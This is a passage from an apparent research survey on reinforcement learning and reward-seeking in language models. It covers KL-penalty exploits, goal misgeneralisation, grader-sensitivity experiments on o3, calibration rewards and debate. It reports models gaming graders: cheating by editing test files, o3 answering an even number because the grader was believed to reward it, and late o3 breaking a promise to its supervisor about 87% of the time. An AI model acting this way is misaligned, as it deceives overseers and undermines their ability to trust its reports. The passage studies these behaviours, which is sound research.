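The penalty also depends on the starting model being worth staying close to. In practice, that model is an imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that staying close to an imitation of trustworthy people does not guarantee staying close to the people themselves.

Suppose a careful doctor never invents a reference, while a model trained to imitate the doctor invents one 1% of the time. The imitation is excellent by the usual standard for predictors, which averages over the doctor's behavior and gives a divergence of about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty for diverging from it. But when the average is taken over the policy's behavior instead, its divergence from the doctor is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the doctor never does.

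Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might have produced the behaviour it has seen, giving more weight to shorter programs. For any program that behaves like the trusted people, there is a slightly longer one that behaves the same way until some new kind of event occurs, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit the data equally well until that event, so the imitator can't rule out the longer one.

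If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator gives the second program at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy can then switch to maximising reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data hardly helps. It makes simple new events rarer, but the divergence needed to exploit the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

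In one experiment, the policy played a teacher in a chat, and the language model Mixtral played the student. The policy earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. Cohen and colleagues set a firm limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead of the usual penalty.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing, and the student stayed silent too. The policy used most of its allowance on the first few silences. Mixtral then assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost none of the allowance. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the untrained teacher 88.7% of the time. With 10 nats, the figure was still 84.7%.

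A limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that the starting model would show roughly once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher stays silent even that often in real conversations. With a limit of 20 nats, the share of silent turns was higher in longer chats, even though the same allowance had to cover more text. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation, not the average per token.

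The same reasoning should apply to flattery. A policy that starts agreeing with everything a user says would be penalized mainly for its first few agreements, because a good predictor would soon predict more of them. Nobody has shown this for flattery, though, and the theorem is about an imitator that no one could build. Cohen and colleagues say their experiment supports parts of the argument but doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

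One proposal is a different kind of imitator, which would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the trusted people gives it, and would ask for help when the accounts disagree. A policy that stayed close to this imitator would, with high probability, stay at least as close to the people themselves. There is no practical version of the imitator yet.

### The missing experiments

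Researchers could settle the dispute over Wen and colleagues' result fairly directly by repeating the human evaluation in all three settings with complete stories, complete programming problems and current models. If raters still accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF, the bugs would not explain the result.

A larger experiment would vary what raters can see by training copies of one model on feedback from hurried raters, from raters with plenty of time and every source, and from raters with help, such as a debate between two models. Training would continue well past the point where the gold score usually peaks, while independent experts checked the answers. If accuracy fell only with the hurried raters, missing information would be the main problem, as in Lang and colleagues' model. If it fell even when raters had the time and facts to judge correctly, people's preferences would themselves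 be leading the model away from the truth.

To measure how much sycophancy comes from the preferences, one could train the same starting model twice with the same algorithm, once on ordinary preferences and once with every choice that favoured a user's mistake reversed, then compare how sycophantic the two models are. Any sycophancy left in the second model would have to come from imitation or from the reward model's errors.

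## Whether correct rewards produce a system that aims at correctness

Hurried raters and wrong answer keys train a model to give wrong answers, and better grading would prevent that. If the grading were perfect, with every right answer in training earning 1 and every wrong answer 0, a well-trained model would usually be right about questions like the ones it trained on. It still might not aim at correctness, because a model that aimed only to satisfy the grader would earn the same rewards.

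### The coin at the end of the level

In the standard demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates new levels endlessly, but during training the coin was always at the far right end. The agent earned its reward for reaching the coin, so every reward was correct.

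When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping the obstacles skilfully. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from ordinary failure in its competence, since an agent that had learned nothing useful wouldn't have reached the end of the level.

Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not reinforce one more than the other. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in even a small percentage of training levels, the agent went to the end instead of the coin much less often.

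That fix doesn't carry over to a model with a perfect grader. To separate "give the correct answer" from "give the answer this grader accepts", a developer would need a training question on which the two differ. But the grader would mark any such question wrongly and reward the model that follows the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give this as a reason why more varied training may not remove reward-seeking, which is choosing behaviour according to what one believes the grader rewards. A model that predicts its grader badly loses reward, but this trains it to predict the grader more accurately rather than to stop predicting it.

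### What an agent pursues when the reward leaves it open

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* examines what determines an agent's aim when the reward doesn't, using mazes simple enough to study exhaustively. The agents earned +1 for reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two goals in turn, sometimes with a decoy in the maze. Each agent then entered new mazes with two objects, such as a blue cross and a red diamond, and the researchers counted which one it reached first.

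Training on red crosses gives no guidance about that choice, but the agents still chose largely consistently. The researchers could give each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs they had held back. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature, and black the least.

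The paper's explanation, called *latent policy gradients*, treats the value of an object as the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the goal's value to some target $v^*$, and the goal's features share the increase. Leaving out a term that lets one feature's value spill over into another's, feature $i$ gains

$$\Delta v_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\,\bigl(v^* - v_{\text{goal}}\bigr)$$

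where $v_{\text{goal}}$ is the goal's value before this stage of training and $s_i$ is the feature's *salience*, meaning how readily this kind of network learns to value it. The sum runs over the goal's features.

Suppose shape has a salience of 2, colour has a salience of 1, the target is 5 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross then adds 4 to "cross" and 1 to "red". In the model, if one object is worth $d$ more than another, the agent is $e^d$ times as likely to choose it, so this agent chooses a blue cross about 20 times as often as a red diamond. The table also shows what happens if a second stage rewards red diamonds.

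| Feature | After red cross | After red cross, then red diamond | After red diamond only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |

After both stages, a red diamond is worth 5, as intended. But a red cross is now worth 5.8, so the agent still prefers its old goal by about 2.2 to 1, even though the second stage rewarded only red diamonds. Because "red" already had value, "diamond" also gained less. In the real agents, too, values from the first stage persisted through the second, and a feature that both goals shared grew stronger at the expense of the new feature.

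The method has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents, and it predicted their choices better than the simpler versions the researchers tried. It also predicted the choices of agents with two goals when it was fitted only to agents with one. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. These results come from one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze.

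The mazes show that the aim a system learns can still be predictable when the reward doesn't determine it. But they can't show how salient "correct" and "accepted" are to a large language model. Researchers knew in advance to measure shape and colour in the mazes, and nobody has a comparable list of features for a chatbot.

### Right answers reached for the wrong reasons

A label usually reflects only the outcome, and Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) how much such a label can leave out. They gave a language model programming tasks and an instruction that encouraged it to cheat by tailoring its code to the tests. They discarded every solution that cheated, then trained the model on the rest with the instruction removed, so that the model seemed to have solved each task honestly of its own accord.

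The model cheated more after training, even on new tasks of the same kind. Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to the written reasoning accompanying the solutions, which discussed cheating more than usual even when the final code contained none. The filter had checked only the code, but training strengthened both the code and the reasoning.

This wasn't ordinary reinforcement learning, because the thoughts about cheating came from the researchers' instruction. Without it, there might have been few such thoughts to strengthen. But the mechanism doesn't depend on where the thoughts come from, and o3 wrote about its graders unprompted. If a model reasons "the checker will only accept a whole number" and then gives a correct whole number, GRPO strengthens the reasoning along with the answer, even with a perfect grader.

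*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* reports a milder result from training that did use verifiable rewards. The researchers chose two problems whose answers a program can fully check: scheduling activities and finding the longest rising sequence within a list of numbers (in 4, 1, 2, 3 it is 1, 2, 3). Each question had only one best answer. Training improved the models' scores, but often by strengthening superficial rules of thumb instead of teaching new ways to reason. Using a rule of thumb is not an attempt to please a grader, so a system trained with correct rewards can end up aiming at neither correctness nor reward.

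In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) suggests asking whether a change to training targets a model's actions or the motivations behind them. Better labels target actions. They can still indirectly reinforce motivations that lead to right answers more often, but only if the model acts on those motivations during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* therefore argues that developers should pay more attention to which motivations a model explores.

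### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Two models with the same perfect record can differ in what they would do if their beliefs about the grader changed. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that notices it could write code that only fakes passing the tests, but solves the task properly because it expects a grader to catch the fake. This is the behaviour the developers wanted, but the model might act differently if it thought nobody would check.

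One possible test is to tell a model what the grader wants and see whether it complies. In one case, a user asked a version of o3 from late in its training for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But capable models often recognise such prompts as tests. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that, so its answer is impossible to interpret.

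Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough either, since a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning in those episodes mentioned grading.

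So Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed the model's beliefs by training. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, written as if a certain claim were true, and trained the model to predict their text. One set might imply that OpenAI's automated grader gives higher marks to *list comprehensions*, a way of building a list in a single line of Python. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how any model behaves, so that the model couldn't imitate behavior it had read about.

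Early versions of the experiment, which instilled one belief at a time, failed. A model that learned that the grader likes comprehensions often inferred that users must like them too, so it could have switched to comprehensions to serve users. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and switched.

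The solution was to put two authorities in conflict. The researchers made two copies of the same model. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer the longer alternative, a for-loop. The other learned the reverse. If $f$ is the feature, $G$ the grader, $D$ the other authority and $R$ the share of programs that contain the feature, then

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

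where $\neg f$ is the opposite of the feature. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero. One that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100.

Percentages understate changes near 0% and 100%, so the researchers mostly reported the gap in *log-odds*, replacing each rate $R$ with $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$. On this scale, a move from 50% to 60% is 0.41 and a move from 98% to 99% is 0.70.

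### What happened during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They tested three features of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program catches errors or stops when they occur. Besides the grader and users, the documents covered OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control. These four authorities form six pairs, so testing three features in two directions took 36 separate training runs for each version of o3.

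Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the growth wasn't just a greater readiness to act on anything in the documents. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on real programming exercises.

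Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers also tested a more serious conflict. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing a task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

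| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Before training on the documents, the late version broke its promise about 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewards finishing changed this little, but learning that it rewards honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. The early version broke fewer promises after training on either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty at length. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern on a task where the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators.

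This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on its prediction of what the grader will reward. It fits the proxy view and is hard to reconcile with the claim that a trained system has no incentive to take its grader into account. But it doesn't test perfect rewards. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the graders in that run were wrong, and a model trained with a grader that is often wrong has a strong incentive to learn what that grader rewards.

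### Checks on models with known aims

To check that their method did not point to the grader for every model, the researchers tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three harder sets of tasks, it still worked for two of the versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, which other tests showed to be the weakest of the three. The original gpt-oss-120b also favoured the grader before any of this training.

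Another check used two models from Redwood Research that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the test files. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5.

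In the cheating experiment, the models trained with a grader that accepted an obvious cheat, and they became much more sensitive to the grader's preferences on matters of style unrelated to the cheat. Fixing faulty graders may therefore remove both particular wrong answers and much of the pressure to satisfy graders in general. The size of this second effect is unknown, because the experiment had no matching run with a grader that rejected the cheat.

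Some doubts remain about what the gap measures. According to one of the fake documents, graders treat comprehensions as a strong sign of expertise in Python. A model that aims at good code might reasonably take that as advice. The conflict with another authority reduces this problem but can't remove it, because the model may treat the grader as more knowledgeable about code than users are. The comparison between early and late versions of o3 is more convincing, since both learned from the same documents, but it comes from a single training run.

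Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. The gap measures how sensitive a model is to the grader, but explaining that sensitivity requires other evidence.

### A failure to repeat the result

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. Two days later Meinke, a co-author of the original study, wrote that today's models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. If the Olmo result holds up, Meinke's claim is too strong, or at least doesn't extend to every model trained with verifiable rewards.

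The difference has several possible explanations. OpenAI was almost certainly able to give o3 far more reinforcement learning than Olmo received, and the effect in o3 was much larger late in training than early. The graders may also have differed. If o3's graders could be fooled more often or in more ways, o3 had more to gain from thinking about them.

The method could have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results. They warn that if the method showed no effect on a new model, it would be unclear whether the model wasn't reward-seeking or the set-up was poor. They also found that models could recall the fake facts when asked directly, yet often failed to use them while working on a task. A weaker model might fail to use them more often. Vigji trained adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, while OpenAI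 retrained the whole of o3. This difference alone is unlikely to be the cause, because adapters were enough to reveal the effect in gpt-oss-120b.

More training with verifiable rewards also made Olmo more likely to say that it might be in an evaluation. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions with 32 billion parameters that differ only in about three extra weeks of this training, and the later one was roughly twice as likely to say so. Earlier in training, imitating example responses had also increased such remarks, and training on preferences had then nearly eliminated them. A model may notice tests more often without caring what they reward, so this doesn't contradict vigji. It suggests that Olmo has the first of these two ingredients of reward-seeking without the second.

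### Why a trait spreads

A theory of which traits spread would help explain why models trained in broadly similar ways end up different. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), led by Teun van der Weij and written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*. This formal framework splits the change in how common a trait is into separate, measurable training pressures. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. The aim is to replace arguments like the one between Turner and Christiano with quantities that both sides could check.

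The simplest pressure of this kind follows from the replicator equation. If a share $m$ of a model's answers show a trait, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = m(1-m)\,\bigl(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\bigr)$$

where the two averages are the rewards of answers with and without the trait. The factor $m(1-m)$ is largest when half the answers show the trait, and zero when all or none do. The bracket is the trait's advantage. Suppose 20% of answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these earn 0.70 on average while the others earn 0.60. The share then grows at a rate of $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.016$.

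Thinking about grading can help a model earn reward even when the grader is perfect. A model that does so may notice that an answer needs units, or check its work more carefully, and so be right more often. Training also reinforces this habit if it merely accompanies success, as it would if long answers were both more accurate and more likely to mention a grader.

### Variety and strategies that work everywhere

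Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. An invented example shows why this could happen. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over a number of environments, and starts with a 1% chance of reward-seeking. Each environment has its own trick, which takes 1,000 attempts to learn. Until the model learns an environment's trick, reward-seeking does better there, and every 1,000 attempts double the odds of reward-seeking in all environments. After that, reward-seeking and the trick do equally well there.

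| Environments | Attempts in each | Attempts before the tricks are learned | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 24% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

With one environment, the model soon learns the trick and reward-seeking stops growing. With ten, it spends the whole run learning tricks, and reward-seeking grows with every attempt. This can happen even if every reward is correct. But the result depends on the assumption that a trick learned in one environment doesn't help in another. If a single trick worked everywhere, the model would know it after 1,000 attempts, and reward-seeking would end at 2% regardless of the number of environments.

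An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, made a similar prediction with a more detailed toy model. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and gives each kind its own level of skill in each environment. Either kind can eventually reach a perfect score. Practising one kind improves only that kind, and the improvement partly carries over to similar environments. Reward-seeking can then come to dominate either by starting out more skilful or by improving fast enough to overtake the local methods before they are too good to displace.

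According to the essay, reward-seeking can win from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the number of environments by some fixed factor makes up for it. The toy model trains until every skill has stopped improving, so adding environments also adds training. The newer prediction is more useful to a developer deciding how to spread a fixed budget.

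The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. The most doubtful is that getting better at a task does not help a model that also reasons about reward. A model that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to write the program. One reader suggested that if reward-seeking depends on skill at the task, the model would do better to keep improving that skill, since reasoning about reward has drawbacks of its own. The essay says instead that letting this skill help the reward-seeker would make reward-seeking easier to reach. The two disagree about whether the benefits of reasoning about reward outweigh its drawbacks, which researchers could measure by comparing the success rates of answers with and without that reasoning.

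All this is compatible with the argument that varied tasks push a learner towards accurate beliefs, because a system can use accurate beliefs for aims other than being correct. A model has to get cube roots right whether it aims to satisfy an accurate checker or to be correct.

Other strategies besides reward-seeking also work everywhere. Another reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over very well between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same goes for working out what is true and reporting it, at least when the questions have true answers. Training in varied environments should therefore favour general strategies over tricks that work in only a few, without favouring either honesty or pleasing the grader.

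The kind of variety in the training tasks probably matters. A thousand different mathematics problems equally reward looking for the correct answer and looking for what scores well. If the training also includes writing poems, keeping customers happy and winning games, looking for the correct answer gives little guidance on many of the tasks, while looking for what scores well applies to all of them. A developer who adds such tasks to make a model more capable may be giving reward-seeking an advantage that better answer keys would not remove.

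### Asking for 12.7 again

The existing measurements can't show that a model aims at correctness. Comprehensions and loops are equally correct, so a gap of zero could come from a model that aims at correctness or from one that is unaffected by the documents. A question with a right answer, such as the sail problem, would be a better test. One copy of a model would learn that the grader's key rounds such answers to 12.8 while users want 12.7, and another copy would learn the reverse.

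| What the model aims at | Grader wants 12.8, users want 12.7 | Grader wants 12.7, users want 12.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| The grader's approval | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Users' approval | 12.7 | 12.8 |

Researchers would need many such questions, including some on which the model isn't already certain, and would have to confirm that both copies had absorbed the documents. They could then train the same starting model twice, once with an exact checker and once with a checker whose mistakes the model can learn to exploit, and repeat the measurement at several points in each run. If the preference for the grader's answer grew only with the faulty checker, correct rewards would be achieving much of what defenders of the grounded-reward view hope for. If it grew just as fast with the exact checker, better grading would not be enough to prevent it.

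The same runs would also test the prediction about variety if researchers varied the number and kind of environments and kept the computing budget fixed. Olmo is a good candidate because its training data and intermediate versions are public. The experiment should include a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader. If the method detected reward-seeking in that version but not in the ordinary one, vigji's result would be evidence that reinforcement learning had not changed the ordinary model's aims. If it detected reward-seeking in neither version, the method would be at fault.

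## Whether telling the truth can be made the best-paid answer

Even an exact checker rewards lucky guesses. A model that doesn't know an answer gets no reward for admitting it, but occasionally gets one for making an answer up. Training with a perfect answer key can therefore still teach a model to assert things it has little reason to believe. Researchers have proposed several ways to reward honesty more. Some change how the grader scores uncertainty, some reward an opponent for exposing false answers, and LawZero wants to train a predictor that gets no reward for the effects of its answers.

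### What a guess is worth

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The usual way of grading encourages guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

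Training then removes the admissions. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" half the time and guesses the other half, and one guess in ten is right. A guess receives an average reward of 0.1 and an admission receives 0, so the overall average is 0.05. The policy-gradient update makes guesses more common because their reward is above that average on the whole, while the reward for admissions is below it.

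Models start guessing before they are trained with rewards. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model trained only to predict text will make up facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often a model will be asked for a fact it has never seen, and a model that imitates confident text fills such gaps with something plausible. Later training could teach it to abstain, but ordinary grading rewards guessing.

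Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a developer wants answers only when the model is more than $t$ confident, a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. The table gives the average score for answering, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | 40% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
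|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

Several national exams in India penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question. One model can then score best at every threshold by answering whenever its confidence meets the threshold and abstaining otherwise. Without a stated threshold, models that answer more readily score best when penalties are small, and more cautious models score best when penalties are large.

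Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and it may rate "I don't know" below an answer with made-up details. Developers compare models on these benchmarks, so a model that answers "I don't know" when unsure looks worse than an otherwise identical one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that adding more tests for made-up facts won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

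*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained several models with a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

The size of the reward for admitting ignorance matters. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.3 for admitting ignorance. A model that starts out right 20% of the time, and can't yet tell which problems it will get right, averages 0.2 by trying and 0.3 by giving up. Training may then teach it to give up on every problem before it has learned to solve any. A model that starts out right 60% of the time averages 0.6 by trying, which may be one reason why larger models did better.

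### Scoring the confidence itself

A developer can avoid choosing a threshold by asking the model how sure it is and scoring that too. A *scoring rule* takes a stated confidence $q$ and an outcome $a$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and gives a penalty. The rule is *proper* if a model keeps its expected penalty as low as possible by stating its real probability of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, $(q-a)^2$. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, its expected value is

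$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model controls only the first term through its report, and that term is zero when $q = p$.

On its own, the Brier score would be a terrible reward. A model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state a confidence of zero and pay no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for being right:

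$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The expected reward is $p$ minus the expected Brier score, which simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the model earns the most on average by stating $q = p$, which yields $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the best answer is the one most likely to be right. The reward therefore favours both accuracy and honest confidence, with no trade-off between them.

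If a model assigns a probability of 60% to the answer 12.7 and 30% to 12.8, its expected reward is 0.36 for answering 12.7 and reporting 60% confidence. Reporting 100% confidence in the same answer lowers the expected reward to 0.20. Answering 12.8 with 30% confidence yields 0.09, and giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence yields 0.

Not every proper rule works. The log loss, which language models learn from when they predict text, is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer would get an average reward of $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is −0.07 at $p = 0.6$ and below zero for most values of $p$ up to about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would still get 0, so a model that was 60% sure of its answer would get a higher reward on average by giving the wrong one. Damani and colleagues show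 that any proper rule with bounded penalties can replace the Brier score, given suitable scaling.

They tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed. To measure the *calibration error*, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, took the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

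| Training | HotpotQA: right answers | Calibration error | Six other datasets: right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A calibration error of 0.37 is exactly what a model with 63% accuracy would have if it always claimed to be certain. The tested model's confidence also distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. In a similar experiment on mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy hardly changed.

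Asking a model to think more carefully reduced its calibration error much less than changing the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating it, its error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped that analysis.

A model can have low calibration error without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that reported 62% confidence for every answer would have almost no calibration error on HotpotQA, but users couldn't use its confidence to judge any particular answer. The trained model did better, giving the right answer higher confidence about 69% of the time when one of its right answers was compared with one of its wrong ones. On other datasets, though, its calibration error was still 0.21, and it sometimes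 gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

### Confidence in the grader's verdict

In the proof above, $a$ stands for whether the answer was right. In training, $a$ is the grader's verdict, so the model learns to output the probability that the grader will accept its answer. This equals the probability that the answer is right only if the grader judges correctly.

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones at random. The report that earns the most is then

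$$q = 0.3 + 0.6\,p$$

A model that is certain of its answer should report 90%, and one that knows its answer is wrong should report 30%. Someone who knew the two error rates could calculate $p$ from $q$. But if the errors are systematic, no single formula converts $q$ to $p$. On the sail problem with the faulty key, a model that knows both the cube root and the key earns the most by answering 12.8 with complete confidence. If the graders are people who usually approve of flattery, the same rule trains a model to flatter them and to report accurately how likely they are to approve.

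So a proper scoring rule removes the incentive to guess with false confidence, but it doesn't correct a grader's mistakes. It works best when a model trains on questions with reliable answers, in the hope that the model will also state its confidence honestly on questions without them. The other six datasets give a first test of this. Calibration error on them fell by about half compared with the untrained model, even though none of their questions appeared in training.

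### Arguments that an opponent can attack

A judge without an answer key could still reach the right verdict if false answers were harder to defend than true ones. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers, a judge decides which was more convincing, and training rewards the winner. The copy defending 12.8 loses as soon as the other cubes it and gets about 2,097 instead of 2,048. The judge can check that calculation without knowing how to solve the problem.

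Debate can also help a judge check arguments that are too long to check alone. Suppose one debater claims that a calculation with a million steps ends in 7. The opponent asks for the result at the halfway point, says which half contains a mistake, and repeats the process with that half. After about twenty rounds, the judge has only a single step to check.

Irving and colleagues turned this into a claim about computational complexity. A judge who reads one side's argument can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers have proofs that are quick to check. If two debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

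The most encouraging results come from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Language models debated questions about long stories. The judges couldn't read the stories, but they could see whether a quotation was genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without either. Judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. In Wen and colleagues' experiment on similar questions, training a single advocate to persuade people made their judgments less accurate, though cut-off stories may explain much of the decline.

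The judges in Khan and colleagues' study lacked information more than skill, and a genuine quotation could supply that information. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, compared this situation with one in which the judges have the same information as the debaters but are less capable. Debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters could. In the second situation, debate only sometimes did better than letting the judge answer alone. That situation is closer to the one that matters most, in which a model understands something that its overseers don't.

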